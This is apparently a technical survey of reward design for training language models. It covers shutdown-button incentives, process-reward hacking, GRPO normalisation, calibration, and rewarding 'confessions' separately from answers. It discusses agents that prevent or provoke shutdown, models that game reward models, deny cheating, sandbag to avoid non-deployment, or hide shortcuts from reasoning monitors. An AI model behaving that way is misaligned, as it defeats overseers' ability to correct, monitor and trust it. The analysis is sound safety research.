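If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent gains by preventing people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it. It might, for example, do something alarming so that the programmers switch it off. The size of the reward affects only what the agent does before the button is pressed. Afterwards, it shuts down willingly whether the reward was too low, too high or right.

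A reward of 10 works here, but only while the task is worth 10. If the agent had an unexpected success that made its task worth 50, it would again have a reason to prevent a press. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction, based on an idea of Armstrong's, that adjusts itself. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown reward plus

f = E[task reward | no press] − E[shutdown reward | press],

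where both expectations take the agent's first action as given. The correction pays the agent for the task reward it has lost and takes away the shutdown reward it expected to gain. Its expected total is then the same whether or not there is a press, so it won't spend anything to change the chance of one. The adjustment doesn't depend on the final action, so the agent still shuts down properly. Boutilier's payment to a forecaster with a stake in a decision cancels that stake in a similar way.

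The correction leaves two problems. The first arises when the agent builds other machines. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery, and making that software obey the button would lower the value of the task from 10 to 9.99. Even if the shutdown reward includes a huge penalty for machinery that keeps running after a press, f subtracts the expected shutdown reward, which cancels the expected penalty. The agent therefore won't give up even 0.01 of the task's value to make the machinery safe.

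The second problem is that the agent acts as though nobody will press the button. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected task reward given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent this same amount after a press, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm.

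Soares and colleagues think that calculating the expectations differently might solve the problem with the coin. They consider the problem with the machinery harder, because it comes from the same balancing that makes the agent indifferent. They are also sceptical of adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button, since the agent would still gain from any method of influence the penalties didn't cover. Their model assumes an agent that maximises its expected reward perfectly, so it doesn't show how often trained systems behave in these ways.

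### Rewarding each step of a solution

Language models that solve problems in many steps have a version of the bicycle's problem. A developer can train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step of a solution, and then reward the first model with the sum of these scores. Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, for a total of 1.7. The solution contains a mistake, but the model can raise the total to 3.3 without correcting it, by adding two harmless remarks worth 0.8 each.

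In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) propose using the lowest score as the reward instead, which in this example stays at −0.5 however many remarks the model adds. They trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual steps, then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems.

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.5% before training. In one example, the first three steps of a solution discussed the problem and the next six tried to solve it. Summing the scores made the discussion more likely and the faulty attempts less likely, so the model was learning to talk about problems without solving them.

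Training on the lowest step score stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 49.3%, but their results on the five tests average 48.3%, the same as training on correct final answers alone. On one test, the model needed about 70% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy with step scores than with final answers alone. Adding the true answers to a tenth of the problems brought the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that improvement came from a single test, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four, all three methods averaged between 45% and 46%.

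Taking the minimum also failed eventually. At about training step 270, in a run that used only step scores, the answers got much worse while the rewards kept rising. The model had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scored each step without information about whether anything followed, and it gave these responses high scores. Taking the minimum removes the reward for adding good steps, but it can't correct a wrong score, and a response with hardly any steps has few chances to receive a low one. Including the true answers to some problems in training prevented this failure.

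Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length but still lets good steps offset a bad one. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares using the average score with using the minimum on medical questions. With the average, the reward climbed to nearly 1, its maximum, while accuracy fell 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. With the minimum, accuracy stayed above the untrained model's.

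Agents that use tools can waste steps in a similar way. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that receives one reward for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage, and another for the result. After 30 updates, the reward for habits was still rising while the reward for results fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight on habits to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 when trained on results alone, so the extra reward made little difference.

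Some designers give no positive rewards for individual steps. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), the rules for individual steps only subtract reward, for example when an agent runs the same command three times in a row or takes a step that does nothing. An ordinary step earns zero, so the agent can't increase its reward by adding more of them. Giving a bonus only once for each milestone also prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers.

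### Charging for length

If extra steps cost money, a developer may want to penalise them. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common reward that gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer 1 minus a small penalty per token (a word or piece of a word). Even if the penalty is small enough that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, the most accurate behaviour may not earn the most on average. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens, and the model has a 60% chance of being right after 1,000 tokens and a 75% chance after 3,000. The short attempt earns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on average and the long one earns 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, so the model earns more by stopping early. The paper reports that simply adding a length penalty often lowers performance.

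*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a gentler rule. On prompts that pass a gate, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 if it is no longer than the median correct answer in its group and 0.5 if it is longer, while a wrong answer gets 0. With this rule, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was 57.3% with 843 tokens, compared with 56.1% and 5,590 tokens for the released model.

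The rule harmed a version of the model that specialised in mathematics and science. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If half of the correct answers are short, the average is 0.75 times the share of answers that are correct. Once that share passes two-thirds, the average exceeds the 0.5 that a longer correct answer earns, so training makes every longer correct answer less likely. *Think Twice* attributes a decline in the specialist to this effect, which made valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens less likely even though they earned more than wrong answers.

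## Does the training algorithm optimise the sum it is given?

A training algorithm doesn't always optimise the sum it is given. GRPO turns the total reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change, on average, which outputs training strengthens, but dividing by the standard deviation can link incentive terms that are otherwise separate. Condition (e), that training optimises the stated sum, can therefore fail even if each incentive term depends only on its own report.

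### From a total to an update

In a small example from Liu and colleagues, a model gives two responses to a prompt, and a program scores each one 0 or 1 on two requirements, such as a correct answer and the right format. Suppose the first response meets neither requirement.

If the second response meets one requirement, the totals are 0 and 1. Subtracting the average of 0.5 leaves −0.5 and 0.5. Dividing these by the sample standard deviation of 0.71 (which uses one less than the number of responses as its divisor) gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response meets both requirements, the totals are 0 and 2, the differences from the average are −1 and 1, and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71, so the model gets no stronger a training signal for meeting both requirements than for meeting one.

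With two responses, any difference in totals, even 0.001, gives these same advantages. In larger groups, GRPO preserves relative differences within the group, so three responses with totals of 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of −1, 0 and 1. It loses the comparison between groups, because a prompt on which the responses differ a lot produces an update of about the same size as one on which they barely differ.

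### Normalising each reward first

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. In the example, a response that meets one requirement still gets 0.71, but one that meets both gets twice as much, 1.41. A final step rescales all the advantages in the training batch together, which keeps the two-to-one ratio.

The comparison covered three tasks. In the first, models learned to call software tools correctly and in the required format. In the second, models solved mathematics problems and earned a separate reward for using at most 4,000 tokens. In the third, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote code. The table covers the first two tasks. Its tool-calling results are averages over five runs, and its mathematics results are from AIME, a difficult competition.

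| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool-calling accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
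| Qwen3-4B, AIME accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME answers over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness reward fell. The correctness reward then recovered under both methods, but it began to fall again after about 400 steps under GRPO, while it kept rising under GDPO.

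On coding, the model earned one reward for passing tests and another for passing them all within the length limit. Training with GDPO instead of GRPO raised the share of tests its programs passed by 1 to 3 percentage points on all four test sets. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods had about the same pass rates, but GDPO led to fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

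These results don't show that the identical advantages caused GRPO's problems. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases in the example, giving advantages of 0.5 and 1. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the format and got it right in 0% of its responses.

GDPO also changes what the model is trained to do. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. Suppose one of two responses scores 1 on the first reward and 0.50 on the second, and the other scores 0 and 0.51. The totals are 1.50 and 0.51, so the stated sum favours the first response. After separate normalisation, the difference of 0.01 in the second reward counts as much as the difference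 of 1 in the first, so both responses have a total advantage of zero. If the second reward had a weight of 1.1, GDPO would reinforce the second response, despite its lower total.

This matters less for rewards of 0 or 1, because with four responses the standard deviation of such a reward is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four score the same. But in tool calling, the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so GDPO probably gave format much more weight than the plain sum did.

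*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to describe images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish between responses with the same total reward, and treats this as a defect. But a designer who adds rewards together has already chosen to count such responses as equally good, so an algorithm that optimises the sum shouldn't prefer one of them.

### How one reward changes the signal from another

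For two rewards A and B, the variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive if the two rewards tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Suppose a model gives four responses, two right and two wrong. Reward A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its variance is 1/3. Reward B is 3 for two of the responses and 0 for the others, so its variance is 3. The table shows how much one point of correctness adds to a response's advantage.

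| Which responses earn B | Variance of the total | Standard deviation | Value of one point of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (B is always 0) | 1/3 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| One right and one wrong | 1/3 + 3 = 10/3 | 1.83 | 0.55 |
| Both right ones | 1/3 + 3 + 2 = 16/3 | 2.31 | 0.43 |
| Both wrong ones | 1/3 + 3 − 2 = 4/3 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Correctness earns the same reward in every row, but B can reduce its effect on the update by three-quarters. A small difference in total reward can also have a large effect. If B gave 0.9 to both wrong answers, the totals would be 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. The right answers would be only 0.1 better, but the advantages would be the same as for correctness alone. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that when rewards nearly cancel like this, the small denominator turns noise into large advantages.

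All the responses in a group share the same denominator, however, so it changes how much one prompt counts compared with another but not the balance between A and B within the group. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, prove the corresponding result for their own method, where a different denominator changes the size of each group's update but not its direction.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) works out this effect for a single reward of 0 or 1. If p is the chance of a right answer, GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of √p instead of p. A small rise in p then counts about five times as much on a question the model gets right 1% of the time as on one it gets right half the time. Both objectives have the same optimum if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, but their optima may differ if it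 has to do worse on some questions to improve on others.

CorrGRPO, published in September 2026, is designed to stop rewards with large ranges from dominating the denominator. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total's variance, although it is almost unrelated to the other two. CorrGRPO keeps the same total reward but divides it by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, which don't depend on the size of the rewards. The sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself.

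Four coding models were trained with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing all the tests and running fast. Every model had higher average accuracy on four coding tests with CorrGRPO than with GRPO, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 47.3% to 51.5%. In a test of agents that had to finish a task while ignoring malicious instructions, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60% to 90% for one model and from 84% to 86% for another, but fell slightly for a third. Adding CorrGRPO's method to GDPO lowered average coding accuracy from 48.9% to 48.2%.

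CorrGRPO gives the same advantages in both cases of Liu and colleagues' example. If only one requirement distinguishes the responses, the correlations sum to 1 and the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5. If both do, the correlations sum to 4, the denominator is 2, and the advantages are again −0.5 and 0.5. Hu and colleagues consider this desirable, because a second reward that always agrees with the first adds no information. Liu and colleagues want the two cases to be treated differently, because meeting two requirements is a bigger achievement than meeting one. Which treatment is right depends on what the designer meant by adding the two rewards, and that can't be determined from the statistics.

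Removing all correlation between rewards before adding them can turn one of them into a penalty. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes transforming the rewards in this way to avoid counting the same thing twice. Olaleye and colleagues tried a similar transformation on mathematics problems, with weights of 1 for correctness and 0.3 for format. The two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, which turned the effective weights into 2.94 and −2.01 respectively. Training therefore penalised good format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Olaleye and colleagues show that, with these weights, the reversal happens whenever the correlation is above 0.55.

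### When one reward is learned first

The balance between rewards also shifts during training. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, June 2026) trained models on the same tool-calling rewards and found that correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps. The format reward was still close to zero at that point and improved only afterwards.

Once a model has mostly learned one reward, the remaining differences in that reward may be little more than noise. In one example, a response has just begun to earn the unlearned reward and is 0.03 above average on it, but by chance is 0.03 below average on the learned reward. The two differences cancel, so the response's advantage under GRPO is zero and the model learns nothing from the response's progress. GDPO can make this worse because it enlarges small differences. In another example, it turns noise of 0.05 into 1.41, almost as much as the 1.73 it gives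 to a real improvement.

He and colleagues weight each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, recalculated for every batch, so a reward that has become nearly constant counts for less. This made the format reward level off sooner, but the gains on the final test were small. The accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. Without the weighting, the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with GDPO (35.6%) than with GRPO (36.3%), whereas Liu and colleagues found the reverse on an earlier version of the same test.

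### How normalisation spoils a proper score

The clearest evidence that dividing by the standard deviation can change the optimum comes from a model with a single reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast yes-or-no events and rewarded them with the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule. They compared GRPO with three algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation: GRPO with that step removed; REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses; and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward.

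The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. A very simple model chose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category. In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B forecast whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. The outcomes came from laboratory data.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
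|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO taught the model to forecast 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Accuracy measures only whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, so it didn't reveal the overconfidence.

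An example with two forecasts shows why this happens. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model gives one forecast of 0.7 and another of 0.9. Under the Brier score, the higher forecast scores 0.08 better if the event happens and 0.32 worse if it doesn't. Its average score differs by 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04, so the honest forecast of 0.7 is better. But GRPO gives the better-scoring of two forecasts an advantage of 0.71 and the other −0.71, regardless of the gap between their scores. The forecast of 0.9 scores better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 × 0.71 − 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.28, and training reinforces the overconfident forecast.

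The same thing happens in larger groups. Suppose the forecasts are all close to q, with a standard deviation of s. Raising a forecast slightly changes its Brier score at a rate of 2(1 − q) if the event happens and −2q if it doesn't. The standard deviation of the scores is about 2(1 − q)s in the first case and 2qs in the second. Dividing one by the other leaves 1/s and −1/s, so on average the advantage changes at the rate

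p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s.

The forecast q has dropped out of the expression. If p is above one half, a higher forecast always gets a larger advantage, even if the forecasts are already too high. Absolute-error scoring, which is improper, creates the same incentive to claim certainty. The log score leads to the same expression.

This is consistent with the result that a shared denominator doesn't change a group's direction. Groups with the event and groups without it pull the forecast in opposite directions, and an honest forecast is best only if each pull has the right strength. GRPO changes those strengths by dividing the two kinds of group by different numbers.

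Removing the standard deviation fixed calibration here but left Liu and colleagues' model unable to learn its format, so neither removing nor keeping the standard deviation is safe for every sum.

### Other steps that raise the same concern

Developers often clip rewards, which means replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Suppose a developer clips the log score at −1, and the model believes an event has an 80% chance. An honest forecast has an expected reward of 0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.38, which is lower than the −0.2 expected from claiming certainty. This example is a calculation, not a training result. Caps and floors on grades can reward lying for the same reason. Limiting the forecasts instead of the rewards, as Bereket and Leskovec did, avoids the problem. PPO and GRPO also use a different kind of clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of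 an output. Bereket and Leskovec tested this kind with very tight limits and found no effect on calibration.

A pass threshold gives one reward only if another is high enough. Liu and colleagues tried one after finding that lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, the AIME accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, and the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. The threshold helped here because it was a deliberate change to the objective, which was no longer a plain sum.

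Some methods train a model only on its best samples. Davis and Recht show that if samples are either right or wrong, keeping the right ones approximately maximises the logarithm of p, which again has the same optimum for a flexible enough model. That result doesn't extend to forecasts. If an event had a 70% chance of happening, and a developer kept whichever of the forecasts 0.7 and 0.9 scored better once the outcome was known, they would keep 0.9 in 70% of cases, and the model would again learn to be overconfident.

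### A bad optimum or a bad update?

When a trained model behaves badly, the sum may reward that behaviour more than the behaviour the designer wanted, or training may have failed to find a behaviour with a higher reward. To tell these apart, a developer can measure the sum as specified, before any normalisation, for both behaviours on new prompts. If the desired behaviour earns less, the sum has a bad optimum, and a better algorithm would only reach it sooner. If the desired behaviour earns more, the problem is in the training.

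Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) report an example of each in *MO-GRPO*, although they describe both as weaknesses of GRPO. Their own method, also called MO-GRPO, normalises each reward before adding them, as GDPO does. In a simulated game, a model chose among 50 options, and three rewards measured the quality of its choice with very different amounts of noise. The same option was best on average for all three. GRPO learned poorly from the two less noisy rewards and earned a lower total than MO-GRPO, which makes this an example of a bad update.

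In the other experiment, models translated English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. After training with GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.60 for accuracy and 0.90 for readability, a total of 1.50. With MO-GRPO it scored 0.66 and 0.69, a total of 1.35. But a separate language model preferred the GRPO translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for MO-GRPO. In one case, the GRPO model answered in simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. GRPO also earned the higher total with the two other models tested. It optimised the stated sum more successfully, but that sum was a poor measure of translation quality, and MO-GRPO produced better translations because it optimised something else.

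A developer can also watch the total during training. In the gene data experiment, GRPO's average log score on questions kept out of training soon began to fall, which points to a bad update. The late decline in Liu and colleagues' mathematics run, where correctness fell while the length reward stayed near its maximum, also points to one.

Both faults can occur together. With a weight of 2 on the Brier score, the sum rewards giving up on hard questions, but Tan and colleagues' model also gave up on easy DeepMath problems, many of which were worth attempting. To look for the cause, a developer could restart training from a model that still attempts those problems. If the model gives up again and its total reward falls, the update is causing the problem. If it keeps attempting them, the first model had probably stopped producing the attempts it needed to learn from.

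## Can the terms be kept apart by separate updates, separate models or strict priority?

Many of the failures of summed rewards come from crediting the whole total to everything the model wrote. When the trivia model answers "Atlantis" with a confidence of 0, the perfect score it earns for that confidence strengthens the wrong answer as well as the number. A developer can instead credit each reward only to the part of the output it concerns, so that the correctness reward trains the answer and the confidence score trains the stated confidence.

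Suppose a model writes an answer and then a report about it. Let gₐ be the direction in which the model's parameters have to move to make the answer more likely, and gᵣ the direction for the report. If the advantages from the two rewards are A₁ and A₂, training on the sum moves the parameters by an amount proportional to

(A₁ + A₂)(gₐ + gᵣ) = A₁gₐ + A₂gᵣ + A₂gₐ + A₁gᵣ.

Separate crediting trains the answer only on the answer's reward (A₁gₐ) and the report only on the report's reward (A₂gᵣ). It drops the terms in which the report's reward trains the answer (A₂gₐ) and the answer's reward trains the report (A₁gᵣ). The answer "Atlantis" then gains nothing from its easy confidence score, however much weight confidence has. Rewarding only the answer or only the report, chosen at random, wouldn't achieve this.

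### Two directions of leakage

A model may distort its report to protect the reward for its answer. Suppose a coding model earns 1 for passing some tests and 1 for a report that its judge accepts as accurate. The model has cheated on the tests, and a denial would fool the judge 30% of the time. If the developer takes back the first reward whenever the model admits to cheating, the model earns 1 by admitting it and 1.3 on average by denying it. If an admission doesn't affect the first reward, the model earns 2 by admitting it, so honesty is better.

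A model may also distort its answer to make the report easier. Suppose a serious attempt passes the tests 50% of the time, but the model's report on whether the program works is right only 70% of the time. A crude cheat passes 40% of the time, but the model can always describe it accurately. Training on the sum favours the cheat, which earns 1.4 on average, against 1.2 for the serious attempt. If only the test reward trains the program, the serious attempt earns more, 0.5 against 0.4.

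### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model's reports separately from its answers. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits can lower the reward for its answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

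This rule removes the incentive to distort the report to protect the answer. But a developer could follow it and still train the answer on the confession's score, which could lead the model to distort the answer to make the report easier. OpenAI also states that it applies the confession's reward only to the confession. Taken literally, this means the model gets no extra reward for cheating in a way that is easy to confess.

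A model could still try to fool the judge that scores its confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training favours the trick. Even if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to exactly where it cheated, and the judge can check that admission instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

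This argument depends on the judge catching omissions often enough. Critics describe a case of tampering so subtle that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing it when a confession leaves it out. If the confession explains the tampering honestly, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking it as inaccurate. A confession that mentions only trivial faults then succeeds 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for a complete one. The developers have replied that they are exploring judges with more computing time than the model, and a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering. With these odds, the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the reward for a successful confession before a complete confession earned more on average.

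One critic suggested adding a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst fault the model truthfully admits. This bonus would have to be credited separately, because if it were simply added to the other rewards, the model could earn it by behaving badly and then admitting it.

### Do confessions become more honest?

Barak and colleagues describe an experiment with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef, alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. The experiment supports the argument that honesty can be the easiest way to satisfy a fallible judge. But the researchers didn't repeat it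 without rewards for confessing, so it doesn't show how much those rewards contributed.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess only 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model broke its instructions in 20% of responses, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

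Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, confessions after training were more likely to acknowledge that the misbehavior made the model fail an objective, and less likely to express only uncertainty.

The trained model did worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The prompt warned that the developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but they still matter because the motive distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary mistake.

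It is also unclear how much of the overall improvement came from greater honesty. Before this training, the model already confessed well, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions among its errors. One critic concluded that training had probably made the confessions more thorough. A member of the team agreed that this might be true but thought honesty might have improved as well.

A small reproduction with Qwen3-8B had similar results and limits. A 4-billion-parameter model judged the answers to a word-count task, while a program counted the words and scored the confessions against the true counts. The experimenter couldn't get the model to discover the cheat by itself, so the prompt told it to put a word count after each sentence. Over 100 training steps, the model kept giving the required count instead of the real one in more than 80% of cases, but its confessions became more honest.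 They stayed honest when a prompt warned that failed answers would count against the model. When a prompt ordered it to claim full compliance, only about 3% of its confessions about failed answers were honest.

Telling untrained models to number every word before confessing removed most of their false confessions. Those models probably hadn't checked their work, and a reward for honesty can't fix that unless it also encourages checking.

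### When admissions cost reward

An accident at Google shows what can happen without the rule that protects admissions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

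The model hadn't learned to take fewer shortcuts. Features of solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably explains why mentions fell in the other run.

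### Leakage through shared weights

Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't always protect it. The 2025 research note *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* reported toy experiments in which penalising a property of a model's output also suppressed that property in the written reasoning, even when the property was relevant to the task.

One possible cause is that the same weights produce both texts. Separate crediting leaves the piece A₁gₐ in the update, but a small step in that direction also changes the log probability of the report, by an amount proportional to A₁(gₐ · gᵣ). This is zero only if gₐ and gᵣ are perpendicular. A model that has learned to hide something in its answers may therefore also become less likely to reveal it in its reports, even though no reward penalised a report.

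Another cause is that the output depends on the reasoning before it. Innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces that reasoning. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* reports that using separate models for the reasoning and the output didn't fully prevent this effect, which suggests that it doesn't require shared weights. A developer can remove the incentive for innocent-looking reasoning by training the reasoning on the task reward alone and applying the penalty only to the output.

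The same problem may affect confessions. Researchers at Anthropic tried to train a model to reserve one marked block of its output for honesty by rewarding only honesty there. In some versions, they also trained the model to lie about the same questions in its ordinary answers, and it began to lie in the block too. No version did better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking it to use the block. OpenAI's results are more encouraging, but its tests were designed to provoke bad answers, not dishonest confessions.

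Developers can also create a link themselves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that using written reasoning to find and fix tasks that allow cheating may put pressure on the reasoning over many training runs. Developers will find the cheating that models mention, so the cheating that remains will tend to be the kind they don't mention. Using confessions to find faulty tasks could have the same effect, even if no confession lowers the reward for the answer it describes.

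*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that rewarding short reasoning can remove details that a monitor needs, even if the task doesn't require them. It proposes training models to preserve information about the output in their reasoning, concentrating on the least informative samples. But this adds another objective that could interact with the rest. For example, the paper acknowledges the risk that training might make a model better at choosing what its reasoning reveals.

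### Separate updates for answers and confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested separate crediting on a model that solves a problem and then states its confidence. The correctness reward trained only the reasoning and the answer, and the confidence reward trained only the stated confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. The table shows average results on five mathematics tests.

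| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness only, with separate classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate updates | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that adding the Brier score to the reward lowers accuracy. Part of the drop comes from asking the model to state its confidence. The model trained on correctness alone got 60.4% right when it only had to answer, and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. The model trained on the combined reward scored less than a point below that 57.4%. It did better on three of the five tests and worse on the other two, which have only 30 problems each.

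They also removed the separate updates while keeping the rest of their method. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.258. This is better evidence that separate updates help. On three coding tests, average accuracy was about the same with their method as with correctness alone (51.5% and 51.4%), while average calibration error fell from 0.287 to 0.175.

They explain that the goals of accuracy and calibration push an overconfident model's confidence in opposite directions. If the model's right answers tend to be its more confident ones, training it to give more right answers also raises its average confidence, which is already too high. In their proof, they treat accuracy as fixed when working out how to improve calibration. In practice, a rise in accuracy would reduce overconfidence, so the conflict may be weaker than the proof implies.

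Separate updates stop the confidence reward from favouring answers that are sure to be wrong, but they don't ensure that the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Ma and colleagues reward the model for a small absolute difference between its confidence and a target, rather than using the Brier score. The target is a weighted average of 1 or 0 for whether this answer was right and the share of right answers among all the samples for the problem. Suppose 70% of the samples are right, the two numbers count equally, and the model can't tell which samples are right. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Since the target is 0.85 for 70% of the samples, the model does best to state 85%, although its true chance is 70%. A Brier score for each answer would make 70% the best report and keep the benefit of separate updates.

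The terms also remain linked through shared weights. When Ma and colleagues trained the model's confidence on samples that the current model hadn't generated, accuracy fell to 56.3%. They attribute the drop to interference with reasoning the model had already learned.

### A separate model for the report

Using a separate model for the report means the terms no longer share weights, but that model may have less information about how the first reached its answer. The classifier in the table is a small network whose only input is statistics about the words the first model generated. Its calibration error was about twice that of training with the combined reward. Damani and colleagues' full-sized classifier performed about as well as joint training, but it requires running two large models.

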